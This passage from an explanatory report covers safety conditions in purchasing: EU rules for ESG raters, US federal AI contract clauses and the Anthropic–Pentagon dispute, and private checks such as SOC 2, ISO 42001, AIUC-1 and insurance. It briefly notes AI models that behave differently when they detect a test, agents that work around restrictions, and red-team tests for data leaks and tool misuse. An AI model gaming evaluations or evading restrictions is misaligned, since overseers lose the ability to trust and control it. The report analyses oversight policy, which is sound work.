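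Berg, Jay and colleagues make a stronger case against relying on carbon figures alone. One large data provider had estimated 80% of its Scope 1 and 2 figures and about 95% of its Scope 3 figures because companies had not reported them. Even an accurate figure can mislead. In their example, a data centre's owner reports zero emissions after buying all the power from a small hydroelectric plant, but the nearby town that the plant had supplied switches to coal.

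They also oppose a single standard rating, which they say would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. People disagree about whether climate or discrimination matters more, and no formula can settle that. Averages also let a gain for one group offset a loss for another, even when most people would reject the trade. A company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of gay and transgender staff averages 40, and it would still average 40 if it treated women worse and gay and transgender staff better by the same amount.

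These objections apply more to common weights than to common measurements. A buyer can choose its own categories and weights, and can set a minimum for each category so that a bidder can't offset a bad score with a good one. But it can't easily measure hundreds of suppliers itself. Berg, Jay and colleagues accept part of this point. They want regulators to standardise what companies disclose and require raters to explain their methods and sort their results into common categories. Raters would then disagree less often about the facts, though their opinions would still differ.

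### What the EU now requires of raters

Since July 2, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has required rating firms to obtain authorisation. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises these firms and can fine them. The regulation expressly leaves them free to choose their methods, on the ground that users want different things from a rating.

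| Source of disagreement | What raters must do | What raters still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | State which factors a rating covers, and whether it measures risks to the company, its effects on the world, or both | Which factors to cover |
| Measurement | Describe their methods and data sources, and let rated companies check the data for factual errors | Which indicators to use and how to judge them |
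| Weight | Publish the weights of the environmental, social and governance parts of any combined score | How much each part counts |

The rules should make disagreements easier to trace, and companies may now catch some plain errors, such as the wrong name for their board chair. According to the annex that Lexaris reproduces, raters must also disclose changes to their methods, and such disclosure might have alerted users to some of Refinitiv's changes. But raters can still measure the same thing in different ways, which is the cause of most of the disagreement.

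The regulation is stricter about conflicts of interest. A legal entity that rates companies may not also sell consulting, auditing or credit ratings. It can seek an exemption for some other activities, such as running stock indices, if it has adequate safeguards.

The regulation partly covers the ESG ratings that buyers use to choose suppliers, and it requires ESMA to distinguish the raters that serve these buyers from those that serve investors. It exempts private ratings that a single client orders for its own use, as well as ratings produced solely for certification. A buyer that commissions its own assessment of a supplier would therefore have to write any disclosure and independence requirements into the contract.

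Existing medium-sized and large raters had until November 2, 2026, to apply for authorisation and can keep operating while they wait for a decision, according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*. Small raters can follow lighter rules for three years. Britain is following more slowly. Its financial regulator published final rules on November 3, 2026, and they take effect on June 29, 2028, according to Wraight (2026) in *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*.

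The drafters of the EU regulation expected raters to get better data from the sustainability reports that European law required. The Omnibus has since exempted most of the companies originally covered, so raters will have to rely more on voluntary figures and their own estimates.

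## Do governments already make AI safety a condition of purchase?

The US government has begun to include safety requirements in its AI contracts, but most of its requirements concern the security of its own data and the political neutrality of a model's answers. It has also punished a vendor for insisting on safety restrictions that officials did not want. California and an advocacy group have put forward other conditions, including one that would bar some developers from government contracts.

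### Truthful and neutral answers

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". According to ExecutiveGov's *OMB Memo Outlines Contractual Requirements to Ensure Compliance With Unbiased AI Principles*, a model must be "truth-seeking", putting historical accuracy, objectivity and scientific inquiry first. It must also have "ideological neutrality", which means developers may not build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs.

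On December 11, 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo telling agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model follows the principles. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), they must also be able to tell whether the model violates a 2020 order on trustworthy AI. That order lists safety and security among its principles, so the memo deals with safety mainly by referring to it.

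Critics object that the memo relies on vendors to evaluate themselves. An agency can meet the minimum by collecting documents that large developers already publish, such as a usage policy and a model card (the developer's summary of what a model can do and how it performed in tests). The memo sets no common test of neutrality. An official who reads a model card without checking it relies on the developer's claims, much as Energy Star staff relied on manufacturers' efficiency figures.

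OMB had some reason to ask for so little. The executive order required it to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and few agencies have staff who could interpret such data. A single official test of political bias would also give the administration of the day more influence over the output of models. But these are reasons for independent checks, which the memo did not provide for.

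The memo does make lying riskier. It makes compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", and the law firm Baker Botts thinks OMB chose those words with the False Claims Act in mind. Under that law, a contractor that makes false claims for payment can owe triple damages, plus a penalty for each false invoice. Employees who know of a false claim can sue on the government's behalf, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 such cases in fiscal year 2025. However, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government can't make a term material just by labelling it so. Materiality depends on whether the government would have refused to pay had it known the truth. Without an agreed way to measure neutrality, prosecutors would also struggle to prove that a model was not neutral. A vendor that falsely claims to have run a particular test takes a much bigger risk.

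### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

AI vendors usually forbid some uses of their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. It refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these exceptions and let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused this ultimatum, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* also describes. At the end of February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Baker Botts notes that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company. The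 government also removed Anthropic from the list of contracts that most agencies use to buy commercial products.

The Pentagon argued that Congress and elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a private company should not have a veto. Officials said they had no plans for either use and that existing law and policy already restricted both. They also did not want to depend on a supplier whose product might refuse a task mid-operation. Any buyer could share that worry, since a vendor can change its usage policy without asking its customers.

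Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can lawfully buy much personal data, such as location records, and a model could combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone. A limit to lawful uses would therefore have permitted more than most people might expect.

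Both sides had serious arguments for their positions on the contract terms. The designation is harder to defend, because the Pentagon could have solved its problem by buying from another company. Such a designation also pushes other contractors to drop the vendor, which threatens far more of its business than losing one contract would.

Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and the order to agencies, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with civilian agencies. Neither court had finally decided whether the government acted lawfully.

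Public buyers normally have more reason than private ones to guard against misuse, but here the vendor's restrictions were meant to limit the government's own use. A rule that leaves misuse safeguards to the buyer won't work well when those safeguards are meant to restrict the buyer.

### From "any lawful purpose" to data protection

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for much of the federal government. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from. On March 6, 2026, the same week as the designation, the GSA published draft clause 552.239-7001 for AI contracts.

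GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting terms of service. GSA was in effect proposing to make the Pentagon's demand a standard term for every AI vendor on the schedule.

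The draft would have required vendors to lift safety restrictions imposed through filters, usage policies and standing instructions to the model. It would not have required them to retrain their models or alter the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a model trained to refuse help with a bioweapon could presumably have kept refusing. Baker Botts therefore overstated the draft's effect slightly when it described it as prohibiting vendors from maintaining safety restrictions. The firm also pointed out that removing refusals could conflict with the draft's own requirement of truthfulness, because some refusals exist where the developer knows the model answers unreliably.

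GSA withdrew both provisions in its second draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new licence covered only the purposes of the particular contract and the features the vendor sold commercially. Companies had also criticised the first draft for its wide scope, ban on foreign components and short comment period. They had commercial reasons to dislike an unlimited licence, so the change is not clear evidence that GSA had been persuaded about safety.

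The new title referred to safeguarding "data within" LLMs instead of safeguarding AI systems. GSA (2026) said in its notice that it wanted comments on a complex issue before deciding whether to act. It received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised objections, including to the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

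GSA released the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19, 2026. The agency issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own acquisition regulation that applies to a category of contracts. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that lists these deviations, lets contracting offices use such language before it takes effect. They may also add the AI clause to existing contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation after another round of public comment, so it has a weaker legal basis than the environmental reporting laws.

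| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor supplies AI or uses it to do the work | An LLM processes government data, unless it is part of a common product such as a word processor | The government buys a product with an LLM as a material feature, including document tools |
| Neutrality and truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Full compliance with the principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
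| Responsibility for suppliers | The contractor answers for every AI provider behind its product | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms flow down to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | "Reasonable" costs | Up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

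The final text drops most of the language about ideology. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the executive order still binds agencies, and they can still ask a contractor how it tested against the principles, even though the clause no longer lists them.

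### Testing, notice and suspension

The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature, such as a chatbot or an AI agent, and the LLM receives or produces government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the clause is automatically removed if only the contractor uses the LLM, and only internally. It therefore doesn't normally cover a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot, although a contracting officer can decide otherwise.

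The government may run automated tests of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it considers relevant. Under the more detailed March draft, agencies could run their own benchmarks at any time on the system as configured for government users, and could keep those benchmarks secret. The vendor would supply the tools to run them. Under the June draft, GSA had to reveal its methods only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor.

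Secret tests are attractive after the Volkswagen emissions scandal because a vendor cannot tune its product to questions it has not seen. But Baker Botts objected that a vendor could lose business over a test it could not challenge. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing the test's subjects and pass mark in advance and keeping only the questions secret.

The clause sets no pass mark for safety, and it allows agencies to test but doesn't require them to. The EPA tested no Energy Star products in the programme's first decade. If agencies also do no testing, vendors will have little reason to fear it. Even if agencies do test, automated benchmarks are unlikely to reveal that a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

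Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must also tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same deadline covers changes that materially increase bias or make the output less truthful. This is probably the clause's most useful safety term, because vendors update their models often and an agency might not otherwise know that the product it tested has changed.

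In the March draft, the seven-day disclosure period began when the vendor identified the change. A vendor that doesn't evaluate its updates may never identify one, so a careless vendor could have less to report than a careful one. The vendor also decides whether a change is material. Because the duty covers only changes, the vendor doesn't have to disclose safeguards that were weak from the beginning.

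The earlier drafts also protected agencies before a model changed. The March draft called for vendors to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a new version before the old one was withdrawn, for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. An agency could then have run its own tests on both versions and compared the results. The June draft required vendors to give 30 days' notice before replacing an LLM. Either term protects an agency better than notice given after its staff have used the weakened model for a week.

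If an agency doesn't like what it finds, it can suspend use of the LLM at any time without waiting for the vendor to attempt a repair. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the vendor may also have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order.

That penalty adds only modestly to the cost of being caught. In the earlier invented example of a $10 million contract, where faking compliance saved $1.9 million, the buyer had to catch more than 19% of fakers if losing the contract was the only penalty. Suppose the order also has a price of $10 million and the vendor pays the full 25%. The buyer must then catch more than

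1.9 / (10 + 2.5) = 15.2%

of fakers. Removal costs could easily be lower than the cap, which would push the figure back towards 19%. A False Claims Act case could cost the vendor much more, but only if it had made a false claim that mattered to payment.

### Who in the supply chain has to comply

Many agencies buy AI from a company that did not build the underlying model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs, using a large developer's model under standard terms it can't negotiate. The March draft would have made this firm responsible for the developer's compliance with the entire clause, though the firm would have had no practical way to check it.

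The final clause is less demanding. The contractor must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, pass the terms down to them, and report a material violation within 72 hours. To show compliance, it can provide subcontractors' attestations and records of its own vetting. Small firms can realistically do this, but the government may end up with signed statements that nobody has checked.

The terms now flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this during the summer, arguing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for data protection, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it. It works less well for safety. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer receives no government data, so the clause probably doesn't apply to the developer, even though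 its training largely determined how the model behaves. The contractor remains responsible for the product, but may know very little about how the developer tested the model.

The clause doesn't require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements down to the suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exception doesn't cover models with only public weights. Full openness helps an agency that worries about hidden foreign influence, because outsiders can inspect the model more closely, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested the model for dangerous behaviour.

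### Which kinds of safety the clause covers

The clause covers data security best. The government owns the data it puts into an LLM and the answers it gets back. Under the March and June drafts, vendors could not use this data to train their models and had to keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. The final text also protects information about how the government uses AI, such as a pattern of questions that reveals an agency's priorities. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had criticised the June draft for relying on this idea without defining it, and GSA added a definition close to one Tillipman had suggested.

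The protections for reliability and against bias are weaker. A contractor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the model answers accurately and objectively and admits uncertainty, and must report changes for the worse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret this language broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns on digital rights, supports testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Vendors will not know either, and could avoid trouble by making their models evasive on political subjects, which might satisfy the test without making the models more accurate.

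The main terms address misuse only indirectly. The government can test for "safety" and vendors must report weakened guardrails, but they don't have to show that their models resist requests for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. One data rule could make misuse harder to find. The drafts allowed people to look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. This protects confidentiality, but a developer that normally reviews suspicious conversations would see fewer of them.

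The provisions closest to addressing loss of control were in the drafts, which required vendors to give officials a way to oversee the system, intervene, and trace the steps behind its answers and actions. Records of those steps would help an agency reconstruct what an AI agent had done, but not determine whether it tends to work around restrictions. Someone would have to test for that before the agency gave the agent access to anything important.

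The drafts' rule on reporting incidents has a similar gap. Vendors had to report incidents within 72 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for network defence. The March draft referred to the definition of an incident in federal information security law, although Baker Botts complained that GSA had not defined the term. That definition concerns threats to information and computer systems, so it would clearly cover a stolen database but probably not a chatbot that gave a member of the public dangerous medical advice.

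The clause also doesn't cover AI without an LLM, such as face-recognition systems or statistical models that flag benefit claims for fraud. These systems can seriously harm people who never chose to deal with them, and an agency that buys one has to write its own terms.

### Conditions on the vendor itself

On March 30, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave state agencies 120 days, until late July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors would describe their safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse images, against harmful bias, and against violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance.

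The order uses the word "certification", but a vendor would only be attesting to its own policies. Asking a vendor to explain its safeguards is still better than asking only for a signature, because an explanation gives details that someone can check later. The order asked for recommendations, so it did not itself add a term to any contract. It also concentrates on misuse and bias, so a vendor could answer every question truthfully without mentioning whether its model can act outside its instructions.

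Newsom's order also responded to the Anthropic dispute. It directed the state's information security chief to review federal supply chain risk designations independently, so that California could keep buying from a company if the state thought the designation was improper. That protects a company from retaliation, but it would also weaken a federal exclusion for poor safety if the state disagreed with it.

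In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed the most demanding condition, which would deny government contracts to developers that fail a security review. Because the condition applies to the developer, it could cover problems that a test of one chatbot would miss, such as poor protection against the theft of model weights.

Only a few companies build frontier models, so the government may be unwilling to carry out a threat to exclude one. Baker Botts points out that federal sales are a small part of revenue for some AI companies, which might leave the federal market rather than accept expensive terms. The government would then lose a supplier, and the developer would keep selling the same model to everyone else.

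The reviewer would also need to be independent of the officials who negotiate with the vendor. The Pentagon used a finding about security risk against a company that had refused its contract terms, and a developer facing a new review could reasonably fear the same treatment. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the review harder to abuse and help developers that fail it understand what they have to fix. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, has more of the necessary expertise than a purchasing office, but like the Pentagon, it is part of the executive branch.

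## What do private buyers ask of AI vendors?

Private companies are not bound by the rules on public tenders. Most of them add some questions about AI to the checks they already used for data security. The number of buyers is growing quickly. Saeri and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that 42% of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33% in January. Companies also get AI without choosing it, when suppliers add it to products they already use. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Checklist for Contracting With AI Vendors to Mitigate Risks* (2026) calls every vendor "effectively an AI vendor".

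| What the buyer asks for | Who does the checking | What they examine | Do they test the AI's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The buyer's own staff | The vendor's answers and documents | Usually not |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm that the vendor pays | Controls that protect customers' data | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body that the vendor pays | How the vendor manages its AI work | No |
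| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor, and the company that wrote the standard | One AI agent and the controls around it | Yes, for some risks |
| Proof of insurance | The insurer | Mostly documents about governance | Only at a few specialist firms |

### Questionnaires

Before signing a contract, a buyer's security team often sends the vendor a long list of questions. According to BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, these lists now include questions about the guardrails an AI vendor has put in place. Many buyers use a standard list so that vendors can reuse their answers. *AI Governance as Competitive Advantage*, from stateofai.pages.dev, notes that the 2026 edition of one common list, the SIG, is matched to ISO/IEC 42001. It also notes that Microsoft has added AI requirements to its supplier programme.

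Vendors answer buyers' questions with attestations, which cost little to produce. stateofai.pages.dev's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* estimates that a vendor can pass a large company's review with $30,000 to $50,000 and 90 days of work. The vendor needs five documents, a quarterly review, and evidence for its answers to 20 questions. Making a frontier model noticeably safer would cost a developer far more. Public buyers also rely on vendors' answers, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines how well that works.

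### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a vendor's controls over its customers' data, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its controls and the auditor checks them. If the vendor promises to cut off departing employees' access within a day, for example, the auditor can take a sample of people who left and compare their departure dates with the dates their access ended. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months, which makes it much better evidence.

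Neither type requires the auditor to ask the model any questions, so a vendor can get a clean report for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The vendor also chooses the auditor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Governments that relied on suppliers' own cybersecurity attestations had even less protection.

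ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is roughly the AI counterpart of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. A company sets policies, assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for managing them and reviews the results. It must also list every control in the standard and explain in writing why it included or left out each one. A certification body checks all this, returns every year, and repeats the full assessment after three years. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give wrong answers or comply with a dangerous request. An auditor will check that the vendor assessed the risk of misuse, but does not have to test whether the model can be misused.

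Buyers also need to read the scope of an ISO 42001 certificate. Amazon Web Services' first, in November 2024, covered four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate was evidence of how Amazon ran Bedrock, but it was little evidence of how other developers had trained their models. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Salesforce and ServiceNow among other certified companies. The certificate therefore does little to help a buyer choose between the largest vendors, although requiring it could exclude smaller ones.

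### A standard for AI agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025 for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. He works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

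Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the working system with simulated attacks, such as attempts to make the agent leak data or misuse its tools. An accredited auditor, such as Schellman itself, reviews the evidence. AIUC issues the certificate, repeats the technical tests every three months and requires a new audit every year.

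ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if AIUC divided them evenly. That may not be enough to find a rare failure. Suppose an agent fails in some particular way once in every 1,000 conversations. The chance that 417 ordinary conversations would all miss it is

0.999^417 = 66%

AIUC's tests are deliberately hostile, so they should find known weaknesses more often than ordinary conversations would. But an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day would still fail in this way about ten times a day.

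Some safety risks are also checked more thoroughly than others. AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools at least every three months, according to the list of controls attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing with the Financial Stability Board. The tool tests address part of the loss-of-control problem, which SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't test. However, the requirement that people be able to pause or stop the agent is optional. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the main control calls for the model developer's own test results, so a buyer with an AIUC-1 certificate still depends on what the developer reports about the most dangerous kinds of misuse.

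Zeltser points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify, and recommends asking which tools, model versions and data the audit covered. He is more worried that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. That gives them a real incentive to certify carefully, but only against losses that the insurance covers.

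### What insurers require

Insurers could become strict inspectors of AI because they pay when a customer's system causes harm, but so far many have looked for ways to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

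The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. The law firm Lathrop GPM says exclusions of this kind could apply to virtually any AI-related claim under such policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the Verisk forms, but nobody knew how many would put them in policies. Some may prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium.

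Many other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini, 2026). Brokers have an interest in cover that they can explain and sell.

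Where insurers do set conditions, they have begun by asking for audit trails, risk assessments and lists of the models a company uses. Like ISO/IEC 42001, these conditions check management. A few start-ups check behaviour instead. AIUC links its insurance to its tests, and *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, Insurance Business, 2026) describes Harbor, which has raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring agents in use could catch failures that pre-sale tests would miss. But this kind of insurance is still a very small part of the market. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, told Hinton that most companies have not bought an AI-specific policy.

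### Do these demands decide purchases?

There is little good evidence that private buyers require AI vendors to show that their models are safe, and much of what exists comes from companies that sell audits. A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* argues that buyers will soon insist on ISO 42001 certification, but concedes that for now they accept a promise that it is "on our roadmap". The certifier BSI advertises it as something to get "before certification becomes a baseline expectation", which implies that it isn't one yet. A common claim is that about a third of organisations have lost deals because they had no SOC 2 report. Even if that is right, SOC 2 concerns data security, not how a model behaves.

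Surveys mostly do not cover what private buyers ask of AI vendors. Schellman's *New Report* (2026) covers more than 500 leaders at large American companies and found that 90% had set aside money for AI governance and 27% called their programme fully mature. Those figures describe how companies govern their own AI, so they do not show whether any company rejected a vendor.

Other evidence suggests that safety is rarely decisive. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Vendor Race* that chief executives of technology companies ranked AI security and risk lowest among their urgent strategic priorities. They would probably rank it higher if they were regularly losing sales over it. But Lee also argues that guardrails shorten the sales process by removing friction for buyers, so some buyers must be asking about safety. Business users in a survey described by Fortune (2026) wanted AI that connects to their existing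 systems and completes tasks without waiting for a person. These buyers may be asking for features that make safety harder, because an agent with more access and less supervision can do more damage.

To settle the question, researchers would need records of lost and won bids with the buyer's reasons. Private companies seldom publish them.

### The risks that large companies mention

Companies' public statements about AI risk give a rough idea of what they will ask vendors. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. About 93% deploy AI in their work or products, and for three quarters deployment is their main role in AI, so most are presumably buyers.

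The researchers collected 539 documents, mainly annual reports and AI policies. A language model compared passages from them with a list of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and risk. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. To estimate the figure for the top 1,000, the researchers counted each randomly drawn company nine times, because it stood in for nine of the 900 smaller ones. The published estimate implies that about 35 of these 100 companies acknowledged a risk:

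(68 + 9 × 35) / 1,000 = 38%

The other 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

Companies mentioned some of the five kinds of safety much more often than others. The match with the study's categories is only approximate.

| Kind of safety | Closest risk in the study | Top 100 | Top 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
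| Reliability | Capability and robustness | 18% | 3.6% |
| Security | AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 2.4% |
| Loss of control | AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |

Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, and no other company in the top 100 mentioned it. Buyers are unlikely to ask a vendor about a risk they have not recognised, so vendors can expect many questions about bias, cyberattacks and privacy but very few about whether an agent might act against its instructions.

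Public documents are an imperfect sign of concern, though. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it on its lawyers' advice. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some safeguard but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported safeguards without acknowledging any risk. Saeri and colleagues also left out model cards, where developers often report tests for misalignment, and their sample does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not listed companies. The 15% figure therefore probably understates how much leading developers publish on the subject.

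### Harm the buyer does not pay for

Saeri and colleagues found no relationship between how severe experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. They connect this to earlier research showing that companies disclose risks that threaten their own finances but neglect costs to the public. Because the public bears these costs, which economists call externalities, even well-informed buyers have a reason to spend too little on safety.

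Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safer agent costs a company an extra $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $5 million and other people $45 million. The safer agent would save the company an expected $50,000 a year (1% of $5 million), so the company buys the cheaper one. The expected saving would have been $500,000 a year if it had counted everyone's losses.

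Lawsuits can correct this by making the company pay for some of the harm to others. If it expects to pay a share L of the outsiders' losses, the safer agent is worth buying when

1% × ($5m + L × $45m) > $200,000

which means that L must be more than one third. Insurance Journal cites a study by Gallagher, an insurance broker, in which AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025. Most AI cases so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. Buyers therefore have a financial reason to ask about bias and privacy. They have much less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon, because a victim would struggle to trace the harm to one customer of the developer.

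A company also can't pay more than it owns. If the company in the example has only $10 million, the safer agent saves it at most $100,000 a year, so it will buy the cheaper agent even if the law makes it liable for everything. Ordinary liability insurance would pay more of the victims' losses, but it weakens the company's incentive further if the premium is the same for both agents. If the policy excludes these losses, the company has to pay them itself, and the victims get only what it can afford. An insurer that charged less for the safer agent could protect the victims and reward the buyer, but it would need a reliable way to tell the two agents apart.

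## Is AI safety following the path of environmental reporting?

Most large companies that use AI are roughly where large polluters were in the 1990s, each reporting what it likes in its own format. The few companies that build frontier models are further along. Laws in California and the European Union already apply to them, and similar laws in New York and Illinois will start to apply in 2027.

### The case that AI is at the start of the path

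Climate disclosure moved from a common framework to a mandate. Saeri and colleagues place AI risk disclosure at the start of the same path, and present their survey as the step in which outsiders measure what companies report. They cite an SEC advisory committee that found American companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent". EU law mostly requires notices to people using an AI system and technical documents for regulators, so an ordinary company doesn't have to report the AI risks it faces or creates.

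They propose that every company report on a standard set of risks, plus those that matter in its sector, and say which safeguard addresses each one. For example, a hospital and a retailer might use the same image-recognition model. The hospital could misdiagnose skin cancer in patients with darker skin, while the retailer could lose money to customers who fake returns.

The closest thing to a common framework is the reporting scheme of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in 2023. The OECD has hosted the scheme since February 2025 and publishes developers' answers to questions about how they identify and manage risks. Saeri and colleagues describe the scheme as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. CDP's first climate questionnaire had the same faults, but CDP sent it on behalf of shareholders who managed trillions of dollars.

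The argument that AI safety is following the path of environmental reporting rests on a single precedent, and even there, the legally required Toxics Release Inventory came before the voluntary frameworks. It still describes most companies well, but it fits frontier developers badly because legislators acted before those developers agreed on a framework.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law of this kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). "Template" seems the better word for frontier developers, because Latham & Watkins compares the three laws in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate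 Frontier AI* (2026) and expects that they can adapt their existing compliance programmes with modest changes.

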